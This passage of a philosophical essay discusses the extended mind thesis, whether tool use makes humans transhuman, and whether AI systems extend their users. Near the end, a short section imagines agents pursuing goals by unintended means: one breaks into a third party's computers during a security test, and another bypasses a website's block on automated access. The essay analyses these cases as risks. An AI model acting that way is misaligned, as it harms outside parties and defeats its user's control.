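Adams and Aizawa also doubt that scientists will find interesting psychological laws that cover brains together with notebooks, photo albums and computers. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, for instance, but notebooks show no such pattern. Clark answers that processes inside the brain may be just as varied. Conscious vision and the unconscious vision that guides fine movements, for example, may work in very different ways.

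The debate is more evenly balanced than either side admits. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They claim that human thinking happens to stay in the head, but allow that thinking could extend beyond it. They are right that an object does not become part of the mind just by being coupled to it. But Clark and Chalmers's case for Otto also depends on what the notebook does for him, so this objection does not refute it.

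### Tools as aids to an inner mind

The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that people depend heavily on tools when they think, but holds that the mind itself stays inside the person, a view called embedded cognition. It can account for the Tetris results without treating the button as part of the player's mind, and it requires much less revision of ordinary psychology. Clark and Chalmers reply that their own explanations are simpler, because it is pointless to mention the notebook every time one explains what Otto does. That works while he has the notebook, but if he leaves it on a train, the explanation has to mention it.

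Rupert also argues that psychologists need to study something that lasts. To explain how a two-year-old develops into a five-year-old, a psychologist has to study the same child over three years, but a child with a crayon is a system that may last ten minutes. Menary replies that a spider needs a web to catch prey but doesn't lose that ability whenever a web breaks, because it can spin another. He thinks people likewise have a lasting ability to make and use written language.

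The spider example seems to support Rupert's argument at least as much, since the spider's ability is what lasts. But his argument works best against brief episodes, such as a game of Tetris or a sum on paper. It is weaker against the case of Otto, who has used his notebook for much longer than ten minutes and relies on it all day.

Miłkowski and colleagues think researchers gain little by asking whether the environment is part of the mind. They recommend explaining in detail how brains, bodies and objects produce a particular ability. Someone studying long multiplication could probably do this without deciding between Rupert's view and Clark's, but the choice matters more to someone who wants to know what Otto believes.

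### How far the mind would spread

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it may be hard to stop there. Philosophers call this worry cognitive bloat, and the whole internet is the usual example. Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that functionalists cannot avoid the problem. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Functionalists want to allow that a Martian could have beliefs even if its insides were very different from ours. They must therefore describe what a belief does in general terms, without the details of human memory.
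2. A Martian could store its memories as ink marks inside its head. If these count as beliefs, then by the parity principle so can the ink in Otto's notebook.
3. A Martian could also have a store of information that it was born with and had not yet consulted. If this counts too, then so do the unread books in a library that someone has just entered.

Sprevak considered this conclusion absurd and took it as a reason to doubt functionalism. Clark and Chalmers would say that unread books fail their conditions. But we still count memories that people distrust, seldom use or struggle to recall as parts of their minds. If the parity principle forbids treating things differently because of where they are, it is hard to see why a notebook should meet a higher standard than a memory.

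A functionalist could avoid the bloat by describing beliefs in more detail, so that only something very like human memory would qualify. This would exclude the library, but probably also the notebook and the Martian. Kirchhoff's *Extended cognition and constitution* presents the choice as one between cognitive bloat and an impasse over how finely to describe what mental states do. Another option is to require that information has already guided a person's actions. But someone who learned the capital of Mongolia at school may still know it, even if it has never affected what she does.

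Tesink and colleagues describe another proposal, from the philosopher Spyridon Palermos, that an object can be part of a person's mind only if the person and the object continuously influence each other. This excludes a camera that someone uses to take one picture. But a closed notebook isn't influencing anyone, so the condition also seems to exclude the belief that Otto supposedly has before he opens his notebook. The condition fits long multiplication on paper much better, because each figure a person writes down affects what they do next.

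### A process, a belief and a person

People use "the mind extends" to mean three different things. A process of thinking might extend, as when someone does a sum on paper. A belief might extend, as Otto's is supposed to extend into his notebook. Or the person might extend, so that the notebook is part of Otto himself. Gertler separates the first two claims in Clark and Chalmers's argument and considers the one about beliefs more contentious.

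An object could be part of a person's thinking without holding any of their lasting beliefs. For example, a woman may use a sheet of paper as part of her thinking while she works out a sum, then throw it away. The Tetris example and Menary's account of written symbols support the claim that objects can be part of thinking processes.

The Otto argument, which concerns what Otto believes before he consults his notebook, supports the conclusion about beliefs. It succeeds only if functionalism is true and we can describe what beliefs do broadly enough to include the notebook but not the library. Even then, it applies only to stored beliefs. Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend entirely on the brain.

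Clark and Chalmers argue that a person's lasting beliefs are part of who she is, so if some of Otto's are in his notebook, Otto himself extends into it. Denying this, they say, would reduce a person to whatever is passing through her mind at the moment. But something can be part of who a person is without being a part of her. A novelist's books may be part of who she is because nobody could understand her life without them, although the printed copies are not parts of her. Otto's beliefs could be essential to who he is in this sense even if the pages were not parts of him.

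The way we ordinarily give credit also counts against the last step. Menary reports Preston's example of using a calculator to subtract 34 from 50. We would naturally say that Preston worked out the answer using a calculator, not that Preston and the calculator worked it out.

Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Tesink and colleagues imagine someone tearing the page with the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after Otto has said he wants to go there. If the notebook is part of his mind, they argue, this could violate his right to mental integrity, which protects people's minds from interference without their consent. But tearing out the page would be cruel even if the notebook were only an aid. Similarly, slashing a wheelchair's tyres seriously wrongs its user, whether or not the wheelchair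 is part of her.

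## Whether humans are already transhuman

The usual argument that humans are already transhuman does not depend on what Otto believes or on how the brain represents a rake. It needs only the means claim and a definition:

1. A transhuman is a human whose abilities technology has raised above their natural level.
2. Tools raise people's abilities above their natural level.
3. Therefore, anyone who uses tools is transhuman.

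If there were never humans without tools, it also follows that humans have always been transhuman.

Tools clearly raise people's abilities, since a woman on a bicycle travels faster than she can run. The definition of a transhuman as anyone whose abilities are raised by tools is much easier to dispute, and the writers who gave "transhuman" its present meanings did not define it this way.

### What "transhuman" has meant

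In *Transhumanism*, the biologist Julian Huxley (1957) used the word for the belief that the human species could transcend itself. He thought that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual potential, and he wanted societies to find out how to develop the rest. He asked why people who can learn the technique of dancing or tennis could not also learn that of mystical ecstasy. The result would be "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Farman points out that Huxley, who liked predicting new technologies, left such predictions out of this essay. Huxley placed the change in the future and expected it to involve humanity as a whole. On his account, owning a piece of technology, such as a bicycle, does not bring a person closer to it.

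The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, used "transhuman" as short for "transitional human". His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) included questionnaires that rated how transhuman the reader was. Kathryn Aegis (1998) copied out eleven of the questions in a mailing-list post, *Re: Transhumanist Declaration*. These include whether readers have implants or electrodes in the brain, carry portable telecommunications, feel free of ties to family and nation, have been into space, or have died and been revived. FM-2030 called anyone who scored higher than 7 "a rare being". He thought transhumans were no longer specifically human, so he evidently did not count everyone with a tool as transhuman.

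In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom complains that nobody ever explained why having a nose job, rejecting family values and spending a lot of time on jet planes should bring anyone closer to being posthuman. The criticism is fair, because the test he is discussing mixes devices in the body with opinions and habits.

Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute and wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, makes being transhuman depend largely on what a person intends. His glossary (More, 2001) defines a transhuman as "someone actively preparing for becoming posthuman", who plans for radical possibilities and takes every current option for self-enhancement. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* treats it as a matter of degree, saying that people are transhuman "to the extent that" they seek to become posthuman and act on it. More's glossary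 uses a different word, "augment", for someone whose abilities technology has expanded "beyond the range of natural humans", and he credits the term to the novelist David Brin. By these definitions, the argument shows at most that tool users are augments.

In an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) describes the transhuman as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman. A posthuman's basic capacities would far exceed those of present humans. He considers whether modern medicine and information technology have already made people transhuman, and calls the question "provocative" but "ultimately not very meaningful", because the concept is too vague to give a definite answer. However, even a vague word can have clear cases. A man with a full head of hair is not bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, a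 hunter with only a spear is clearly not transhuman in Bostrom's sense.

BioEdge's *Are we already living in a transhumanist reality?* (2025) quotes Mary Harrington, a columnist critical of transhumanism, as calling the contraceptive pill the first transhumanist technology. Her test is the technology's purpose. Earlier medicine, she says, was meant to fix what had gone wrong with the body, whereas the Pill was meant "to interrupt normal in the interests of individual freedom".

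### Seven cases

These definitions classify particular technologies differently. The table below applies four of them to seven cases. The last case is an uploaded mind, a hypothetical personality transferred from a brain to a computer. Under FM-2030's definition, "yes" means only that the case would count towards a reader's score.

| Case | Raises abilities above the natural level | FM-2030's eleven questions | Bostrom's intermediate form | Harrington's test |
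|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | Yes | No | No | No, it leaves the body as it was |
| Spectacles | Above the wearer's own level only | No | No | No, they correct a fault |
| Vaccine | Yes | No | Unclear | No, it works through normal immunity |
| Pacemaker | Above the patient's own level only | Yes, as an implant | Unclear | No, it corrects a fault |
| Contraceptive pill | Yes, if control over fertility is an ability | No | Unclear | Yes |
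| Brain implant | Depends on what it does | Yes, on two questions | Perhaps, if it greatly extends thought | Depends on what it does |
| Uploaded mind | Yes | Not covered | Already posthuman, if enhanced | Yes |

Only the argument's definition counts the spear, the example on which the argument most depends. But even this definition is unclear about spectacles, which usually give the wearer the sight that most people have without them. They raise her above her own natural level but not above the human one, and the definition does not specify which level counts. If a person's own level counts, a pacemaker makes a patient transhuman by letting his heart do what healthy hearts do.

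Huxley and More have no columns because, for them, having a particular device does not determine whether someone is transhuman. On More's definition, a man with electrodes in his brain who only wants to hold a cup without shaking is not transhuman. A healthy woman without implants might be, if she follows the research, takes every enhancement available and is planning for future ones.

### Whether humans ever lived without tools

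The claim that humans have *always* been transhuman also requires that humans have never lived without tools. Butler went further and guessed that our ancestors learned to walk upright by carrying sticks.

The dates of the oldest surviving tools do not support him. Footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that some hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, were walking upright about 3.7 million years ago. Leg bones suggest that others did so more than four million years ago. Stone tools from Lomekwi in Kenya, among the oldest found, are about 3.3 million years old.

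But Butler's ape carried a stick, and wood usually rots. Chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs, which would leave no trace after a million years. Our ancestors may well have used wooden tools long before they made stone ones, so Butler could be right that tools came before upright walking. He would still need a reason to think that using sticks caused upright walking, since chimpanzees use sticks but mostly walk on all fours.

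Tools might have affected the body later. *Homo erectus* had longer legs and shorter arms than earlier hominins, which makes it the first that seems adapted to living on the ground, according to Nield's *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected* (2026). Its oldest fossils date back about two million years, according to IFLScience's *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old* (2026). Hominins had been making stone tools for more than a million years by then, so there was plenty of time for tools to influence the change, though this doesn't show that they did.

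The primatologist Richard Wrangham makes a more specific proposal. He argues that cooking allowed *Homo erectus* to evolve smaller teeth and a smaller gut, because soft food takes less chewing and digesting. (Guts do not fossilize, so researchers estimate their size from ribs and hips.) The dates leave a gap here too. *Humans Were Using Fire Long Before Scientists Thought Possible, Study Says* (Phelan, 2026) describes evidence from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where researchers have dated the earliest known use of fire by *Homo erectus* to between 1.07 and 1.79 million years ago. Even the earlier date is some 200,000 years after the oldest fossils of the species. Perhaps earlier fires left no trace, or perhaps the first members of the species softened their food by pounding it. *Homo erectus* may also have used fire without cooking on it.

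Whether there were ever humans without tools therefore depends on who counts as human. Our own species, *Homo sapiens*, appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, about three million years after the tools at Lomekwi, so it has probably always had tools. If "human" includes every ancestor that walked upright, nobody knows whether some humans lived without them.

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, drawing on the palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, proposed a closer connection between humans and tools. Critical Posthumanism explains that he described a "structural coupling" in which humans create technology and technology creates them in turn. Philosophers influenced by Stiegler use the term "originary technicity" to mean that technology belongs to being human from the start. They reject the view, which Arthur Bradley traces to Aristotle, that a tool is added to an already complete human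 and does good or harm depending on who uses it. The same entry suggests that a society that gave up technology might no longer be human.

Humans and tools could have shaped each other while remaining separate, as a teacher and a pupil do. But if Stiegler is right that being human includes having tools, then a woman with a spear is simply human, and she would need something other than a tool to become transhuman.

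This creates a problem for the claim that humans have always been transhuman. The claim requires humans to have used tools from the beginning, and it is stronger if tools also shaped our teeth, guts and hands. But the more tools shaped the human body, the less sense it makes to speak of a natural level of ability that tools exceed. If human teeth evolved to chew cooked food, for example, then chewing it is within their natural ability.

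### Whether the word marks a difference

"Transhuman" should distinguish some people from the merely human, but it can't if every human who ever lived is transhuman. All humans are mammals too, but "mammal" is still informative because it distinguishes humans from animals such as lizards. The argument also applies too broadly to other animals, since a chimpanzee that uses a twig to reach termites its fingers cannot would have to count as more than a chimpanzee.

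How easily someone can reverse a change is a poor guide to how drastic it is. Nobody can undo a vaccination, and a literate adult cannot decide to stop being able to read, but a surgeon may be able to remove a brain implant. People sometimes object that glasses and gene changes are too different to share a label because a person can remove only the glasses, but that difference doesn't show that gene changes are more drastic.

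Reversibility matters more for correcting mistakes, especially if the change passes to people who never agreed to it, as changes to the genes of sperm, eggs or early embryos can. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that our descendants will presumably have better technology and could undo whatever they disliked. This may be true of a trait such as height, but it is less reassuring about changes to what people want, since someone whose ancestors had made her more contented might never wish to undo the change.

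Defenders also say that a brain implant differs from a spear only in degree, but differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind. A child becomes an adult gradually, yet the two are different enough for the law to treat them differently. Bostrom allows that posthumans could result from many smaller changes that are "cumulatively profound", and he thinks wearable computers might contribute. The phone in the cyclist's pocket could therefore be a small step towards something posthuman, but that does not mean she has already gone far.

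The phrase "natural level" has no fixed meaning either. Bostrom says the average human life span was between 20 and 30 years for most of our species' history, so most people today live "highly unnaturally long lives". By that measure, almost every pensioner counts as transhuman, though the average was low partly because so many children died.

What people consider normal can also change within a few decades. Discover's *When Will We Be Transhuman?* bases its test on how far a technology changes people's definition of a "normal" human. Answering yes to FM-2030's question about portable telecommunications marked a person as unusual in 1989, but today the cyclist would answer yes without considering herself unusual.

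Defining the natural level as whatever an adult can do with bare hands would make it clear enough to measure. But "transhuman" would then mean only "able to do more with a tool than without one", so the transhuman claim would be the same as the means claim.

### What people use the claim for

Some transhumanists appeal to the long history of tools to make radical enhancement seem less strange. Bostrom writes that people have been manipulating nature "since the invention of the wheel". His history of the movement begins with the claim that the desire for new capacities is as old as the species, and mentions Gilgamesh, the king in a Sumerian epic who went looking for a herb that would save him from death. (Gilgamesh found the herb, but a snake stole it, so the story shows only how old the desire is.)

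Farman observes that transhumanists also often claim a radical break with human history. Robert Ettinger, who founded the movement to freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, wrote in 1989 of "a discontinuity in history", with mortality and humanity on one side and immortality and transhumanity on the other. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More says that people can become something "no longer accurately described as human". A long series of small changes could end in a radical break, so the claims of continuity and of a break are compatible. But an enhancement that makes people immortal is not much like an early tool such as a spear, and it is suspicious if someone emphasizes the break when describing the benefits and the continuity when answering objections.

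Harrington also believes that the transhumanist era has begun, but she regrets it. According to BioEdge, she thinks technology has turned parts of nature that law and custom used to manage into matters of supply and demand, more than it has freed women from nature. She believes the resulting market in the human body mostly benefits people who already have power and privilege, a worry that recalls Butler's joke about rich men having more limbs. She calls nearly all adult women in the developed world transhumanists because they have accepted that being a full person depends on interrupting their fertility.

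They have probably not all accepted this. A woman may take the Pill because she does not want a baby this year, without any theory about what makes someone a full person. Technology had also interrupted normal functions before the Pill. Surgeons had been using ether to make healthy brains unconscious since the 1840s, although they did so to repair something else. Harrington may still be right about the market, but her evidence would then be about who profits from reproductive technology, and calling its users transhumanists would not strengthen that evidence.

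The feminist scholar Donna Haraway also said that we are all cyborgs, but according to Coyne's *The "intellectual cyborg"*, she developed the idea into a critique of male-dominated capitalism. Farman's account of humanism helps explain why such critics distrust the idea of a fixed human essence. Europeans who claimed to speak for all humanity also barred women from politics, claiming they had less reason than men, and excluded colonized and enslaved peoples from their idea of the human. Without a pure human nature, no one can be judged to fall short of it. Haraway ended her manifesto by saying she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess, and Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Manifesto* has a section headed "I Would Rather be a Transhuman than a Cyborg".

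Hayles reaches a similar position through biology. She cites Lynn Margulis's theory that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from independent organisms that other cells absorbed. She thinks people are now forming strong symbiotic bonds with computers, and calls the resulting groups of humans and machines cognitive assemblages. Mitochondria are an excellent example of a separate organism becoming part of another, but they are bound to the cell in ways that a laptop is not bound to its user. They live inside the cell, can no longer survive outside it, and pass to new cells when it divides.

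Even if Haraway and Hayles are right that there is no fixed human essence, that does not make anyone transhuman in Bostrom's sense. He complains that some authors write as if people could become posthuman by changing how they think of themselves, and insists that it would take radical changes to brains and bodies. Bostrom and Haraway are discussing different things, so Haraway can be right about who has benefited from the idea of human nature even if no human body ever changes. Coyne endorses the warning that posthumanism loses its critical edge when people take it literally.

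### From precedent to permission

The best-known argument from precedent answers the fear that enhancement would destroy human dignity. Bostrom notes that, unlike hunter-gatherers, we read and write, live in cities, drive cars and file taxes, and that our life expectancy is three times what it was in the Pleistocene. He suggests that a hunter-gatherer might think us posthuman already. He argues that these changes have not taken away our moral status or made us base, so becoming posthuman by today's standards "need not" deprive our descendants of their dignity.

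Writing and medicine are good counterexamples to the claim that mastering our own nature must degrade us. Leon Kass, one of Bostrom's main opponents, called homogenization, mediocrity and drug-induced contentment "the inevitable results" of such mastery. Anyone who thinks technology always degrades people has to explain why writing and medicine didn't.

But showing that a change need not be degrading does not show that it is permissible. According to Bostrom's history, American authorities forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and the practice did not become more acceptable as it grew older. Bostrom mocks people who argue "It is good because it's the way it has always been!" He thinks we have to compare the possible consequences of a technology and estimate how likely each one is. By that standard, the long history of tools does not show that any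 particular use of technology is permissible.

The comparison with hunter-gatherers has another weakness. First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"* calls it "inapt", because those ancestors were already fully human and not fundamentally different from us. Bostrom could welcome part of this reply, since it concedes that people can live through enormous changes and remain human. But people learn, build or own almost everything on his list. A hunter-gatherer's baby raised in a modern city would presumably learn to read, drive and file taxes. By contrast, Bostrom suggests that posthumans might have thoughts that could not fit into a human brain, so a human baby could not have them however it was raised. Our experience with cars and supermarkets is therefore little evidence of what such a change would do to people.

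In vitro fertilization is a closer precedent, because it concerns how people come to exist. In the 1970s, critics predicted that children would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned they had started life in a test tube. Bostrom says this proved entirely false, and uses the case to argue against similar predictions about genetic enhancement. The case shows that confident warnings can be wrong. But people learned that the children were all right by seeing how they grew up, and could not have worked it out in advance from the history of spectacles and vaccines.

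## When an AI system counts as an extension of its user

Some AI systems work for hours without supervision and choose how to do a task. Few earlier tools chose anything. A spear goes where someone throws it, and spectacles do nothing until someone puts them on. The history of tools therefore helps little in deciding whether such an AI system could be part of its user.

In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold object to the usual picture of humans and AI as separate systems whose goals need to be aligned. Many AI programs never do a whole job alone. A person uses them while thinking, and her way of thinking changes as she gets used to them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept the claim that the mind can extend beyond the head, and they apply it to these programs. They define a cognitive extender as something physical or virtual outside the head that improves a person's thinking by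 working closely with it, and whose benefit is lost when the extender is gone. By this definition, the sun is a cognitive extender for someone who navigates by it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

### From outsourcing to learning

Hernández-Orallo and Vold place AI systems on a range, which they illustrate with translation. At one end, a woman outsources the work by having a program translate a whole novel. The program is no more part of her than a translation agency would be. At the other end, she studies how the program handles difficult sentences until she has internalized its methods and no longer needs it.

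An AI extender falls between these extremes. Suppose the woman knows a little of both languages and works with an interactive translator every day. She lets it translate the easy sentences, translates the ones it tends to get wrong herself, and corrects whatever makes no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the result to be much better than she or the program could produce alone. To work this way, she has to know where the program fails, though she doesn't need to understand how it works.

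The same program could therefore be an outside service to one person and an extender to another, depending on how they use it. Drugs that sharpen attention are not extenders, because they change the brain and add nothing outside it.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A with an extender E, and A + E for a person and a system working as a team. They argue that A alone should own whatever A[E] creates, whereas a team would share ownership of what it creates.

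### Whether an extender can be autonomous

Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that a system must lack autonomy to be an extender. If it can do the task by itself, they say, the person is collaborating with it rather than being extended by it. Under this rule, Butler's coachman would not count as one of his employer's limbs. But they do not apply the rule consistently, since they also allow that a parent, who is autonomous, can extend a child's mind.

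In *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) argue that an autonomous system can extend its user, and that an extension need not improve her thinking. They distinguish three relations between a person and an AI system. Roughly, in a constitutive relation the person could not do the task without the system, in a complementary relation they share the work, and in a substitutive relation the system takes over the task.

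Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue convincingly in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that a device need not improve its user's thinking to count as an extension of it. They imagine a man called Jari who buys a device to enhance his memory. At first it brings back forgotten details of his past, but then it starts to feed him vivid scenes that never happened, and he acts on them. If an extension had to improve its user's thinking, the device would have stopped being part of Jari's memory when it began to mislead him. But people's own memories mislead them too, and we still call them memories. Bianchini (2026), in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, similarly allows that AI can support thinking, harm it or make no difference.

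The point about autonomy is harder to judge because the word covers several things. A person's memory often works without instructions. A name may come to her an hour after she stopped trying to remember it, and we would still say that she remembered it. So a system that starts unprompted could still be an extension. There is more reason to doubt that a system is an extension if it chooses how to reach a goal or serves a goal that differs from the user's, and it can do either without the other.

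Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, sets autonomy aside and proposes three other conditions for a system to be part of a person's thinking:

1. The system and the user adapt to each other. It learns how she in particular decides things, she comes to depend on it in particular, and this goes on for at least six months.
2. The system does the same job as her own thinking. Other people cannot tell its output from hers, even in situations it has not met before.
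3. What the system does has real effects on her affairs, and those effects influence both of them in turn.

A spell-checker fails the first condition, because its user could switch to another one and hardly notice. Zhao thinks that AI agents built from an employee's records can meet all three. A company collects her messages, procedures and past decisions, and gives them to an agent that answers colleagues and approves requests on her behalf. (Zhao also says that present versions capture only a snapshot of the employee, which makes it doubtful that they adapt to her as the first condition requires.)

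These conditions measure how well a system fits and imitates someone, but a system can do both while remaining separate from that person. A secretary who has worked for the same director for twenty years may write letters that nobody can tell from the director's own, yet he is not part of the director. The company's agent is an even worse candidate in one respect, because it could go on approving requests in the employee's style after she resigned, when she would have no say in them.

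In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies his view that people are cyborgs by nature to their work with AI. But the fact that people generally tend to think with outside help does not establish which helpers become part of the person.

### Trusting a language model

Clark and Chalmers required that a person have easy access to an outside source, use it constantly and trust it automatically. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, meet the first two conditions for many people. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can answer almost any question within seconds.

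Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, turned the usual question round and asked whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They built "Digital Andy", which answers questions as Clark would, using a store of his writings outside the model. It works like this:

1. Smart and colleagues divided 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all, into 7,931 paragraphs. (They also tried longer sections.) Another model turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, such that paragraphs with similar meanings got similar numbers.
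2. When someone asks a question, an app has it turned into numbers in the same way and finds the 20 paragraphs that match it best.
3. The app sends these paragraphs to the language model together with the question, and the model writes an answer.

When given the paragraphs, the model described Otto as the man with the notebook and could say that Clark had a cat called Lolo, but without them it explained that Otto was a name of Germanic origin. However, it also identified Otto correctly when the researchers removed the paragraphs and merely told it to impersonate Clark. Clark's work was presumably in its training data, so the paragraphs were partly redundant as an outside store.

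Smart and colleagues do not think redundancy rules out an extended mind. Someone who could multiply two numbers in her head may still use paper, and if working on paper is ever part of thinking, it is part of hers then. They are more troubled by how the model gets its information. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas the app searches the store and passes the results to the model. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they disagree among themselves about how much this difference matters.

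Newer systems avoid the problem because the model decides when to search. It also looks up the information and decides what to do with it, which makes it more like Otto and less like his notebook. This strengthens the case that the model has a mind that extends into a database, but weakens the case that it is a passive part of somebody else's mind.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that a well-used language model fails the condition of automatic trust and is therefore "consulted, not extended". Otto does not check what he reads in his notebook, but a sensible user checks a language model's output, because it can be wrong and sound confident.

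They call automatic trust the main failure when people work with AI, and their evidence includes two experiments. In one, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when they were given wrong readings that they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the other, recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

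But Margondai and colleagues also report failures caused by too little trust. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, against 74 percent for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Automatic trust is clearly a common cause of failure, but this evidence does not show that it is the main one. Much of the evidence comes from older systems, and how far a user should trust a model depends on the model and the task.

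Their argument also has the odd consequence that a chatbot would be part of a careless student's mind but not a careful one's. Clark and Chalmers's condition depends on how much people actually trust a source, even if that trust is unwise, so only the student who believes everything the chatbot tells him meets it. Margondai and colleagues suggest recognizing a second kind of extension, for adaptive systems, in which the user trusts each answer only as much as it deserves. But people also try to trust doctors and newspapers that way, without considering them parts of themselves.

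### Words the user was about to say

Some AI systems contribute before there is anything to check. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes someone telling colleagues about the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. She starts to say that his writing is too... but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and she accepts it and carries on. The opinion is hers, even though a colleague supplied the word. An AI system that completes sentences as a person writes can supply words in the same way.

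Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this midtention, because it lies between intending something yourself and extending your thinking into an object. It occurs when a system's output becomes part of what a person is intentionally creating, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. They compare it to making pottery with clay that anticipates the potter's hands and starts to shape itself.

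In this account, it matters how finely the person's and the system's contributions mix. If a person types a request and gets back a finished picture or a page of text, she and the system are having something like a conversation. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo put many present uses of ChatGPT in this category. Midtention happens on a smaller scale, word by word or note by note, while the person is still working out what she wants to say. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that errors still limit midtention and that some of their examples are largely fictional.

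They also deny that midtention is a social relationship, because they do not think generative AI has purposes of its own. Its output has the structure of purposeful work because the AI learned from what people wrote for their own purposes. This standard for autonomy is demanding, and even a system that works alone all day might not meet it.

Feeling that an idea is your own is weak evidence that it is. Pérez-Verdugo's example is a smart racket that adjusts a tennis player's strokes as she makes them. She may feel absorbed in the game and never notice that the racket is making some of the corrections. Similarly, a writer who accepts a suggested word may feel that she was about to think of it, whether or not she was. If a system can help form a user's intentions, we need to ask how she came to want something as well as whether the system carries it out.

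### Four questions about control

Four questions sort these cases better than the single word "autonomy":

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the means?
3. Can the user follow each step and stop it?
4. Does the system also serve someone whose interests may conflict with the user's?

A system is most clearly an extension of its user if she sets the goal, chooses the means, and can follow and stop each step, and if the system serves nobody against her interests. Following and stopping the steps does not require her to understand how the machine works internally. A step here is a point at which the system could have done something else that she would care about. A calculator's circuits go through many states, but none of them is a choice between ways of doing her accounts.

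The four questions test whether a system acts as an extension of its user. They are about whose action something is, which can differ from what belongs to whom. If someone grabs a woman's arm and knocks over a glass with it, the act is not hers, even though the arm is. Similarly, a person's own brain could fail the questions, since nobody can follow how they remember a name, and still belong to that person. The questions also leave open whether a system is part of its user's mind. A calculator can pass all four and still be, as Rupert would say, only an aid to a mind that stays inside the skull.

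The table applies them to five cases.

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Can the user follow and stop each step? | Whom else it may serve | Extension of the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The user | The user, who picks the operations | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Map app | The driver | The app suggests a route | Yes, turn by turn | The provider | Mostly, while she can overrule it |
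| Chatbot checked line by line | The user | The model drafts and the user decides what stays | Yes, for the text | The provider | Partly: she consults it, but the checked text is hers |
| Coding agent left alone for a day | The user, in outline | The agent | No, though she may be able to halt it | The provider | No, it acts for her |
| Hired accountant | The client | The accountant, within the law | No, though the client can dismiss her | Herself and her other clients | No, she is another person |

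How much control a person keeps when using a navigation app depends on how they use it. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her app on and does not question it while everything seems to be going well. They treat her and the app as a single unit. She chooses the destination and could ignore a turn, so most of her trips are as much her own as if she had used a paper map. But if she follows the app without ever considering another route, she can overrule it only in theory.

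It is hard to decide whether a chatbot counts as an extension of its user because more control over its output means less automatic trust in it. The more carefully the user checks the output, the less the chatbot resembles Otto's notebook, which he trusts without checking, but the more the final text is her own work. Trust may matter more for deciding what the user believes, while control is the better guide to who wrote the text.

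A coding agent resembles an accountant more than a calculator. But the same model would be close to an extension of a programmer when they approve every line it suggests, and would be an agent when they leave it to build a whole program.

The view that AI belongs to the self also seems to depend on answering the first question. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that people should treat AI as part of human cognition and look for safety in the joint system. But it expects humans to remain responsible for setting goals and judging values, while AI searches for patterns and combines information. It would be hard to divide the work this way without knowing which part is the human.

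### When an agent chooses the wrong means

An agent can pursue the goal people gave it by means they did not intend. Suppose a company tells an agent to break into a practice network as a security test, and says that everything it can reach is simulated. But someone has mistakenly connected the network to the internet. Following the company's instructions, the agent finds another firm's computers, assumes they are part of the exercise and breaks into them too, although nobody meant to attack that firm.

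The mistake can also be less dramatic. A programmer might ask an agent to collect prices from a website that blocks automated visitors. She would expect it to stop and tell her about the block, but it might bypass it instead.

An AI agent differs from badly set-up equipment, even if people made the mistakes in the security tests, because it may look for another way to complete its task when something blocks it. Faulty brakes can also cause damage that the driver meant to avoid, but they do so by failing to work. A spade that hits a buried pipe doesn't look for another way into the ground. The agent's ability to get round obstacles is also what makes it worth leaving to work unsupervised.

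A machine can be dangerous even when it pursues its user's own goal, because it may choose means she would have forbidden if she had thought of them. This supports Hernández-Orallo and Vold's decision to treat autonomous systems separately, at least when "autonomous" means choosing one's own means. Cassinadri and Bianchini may still be right that such a system can extend its user's thinking, since she can learn a great deal from its work, but what it does in the meantime is not simply her own action.

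### Who controls the tool

The company behind a chatbot can alter it overnight or withdraw it, while a carpenter's hammer does not change after she buys it. McLuhan, who thought of all media as extensions, saw a similar danger in commercial media. In *Understanding Media*, he warned that people who let private interests take "a lease on our eyes and ears and nerves" would not really have any rights left.

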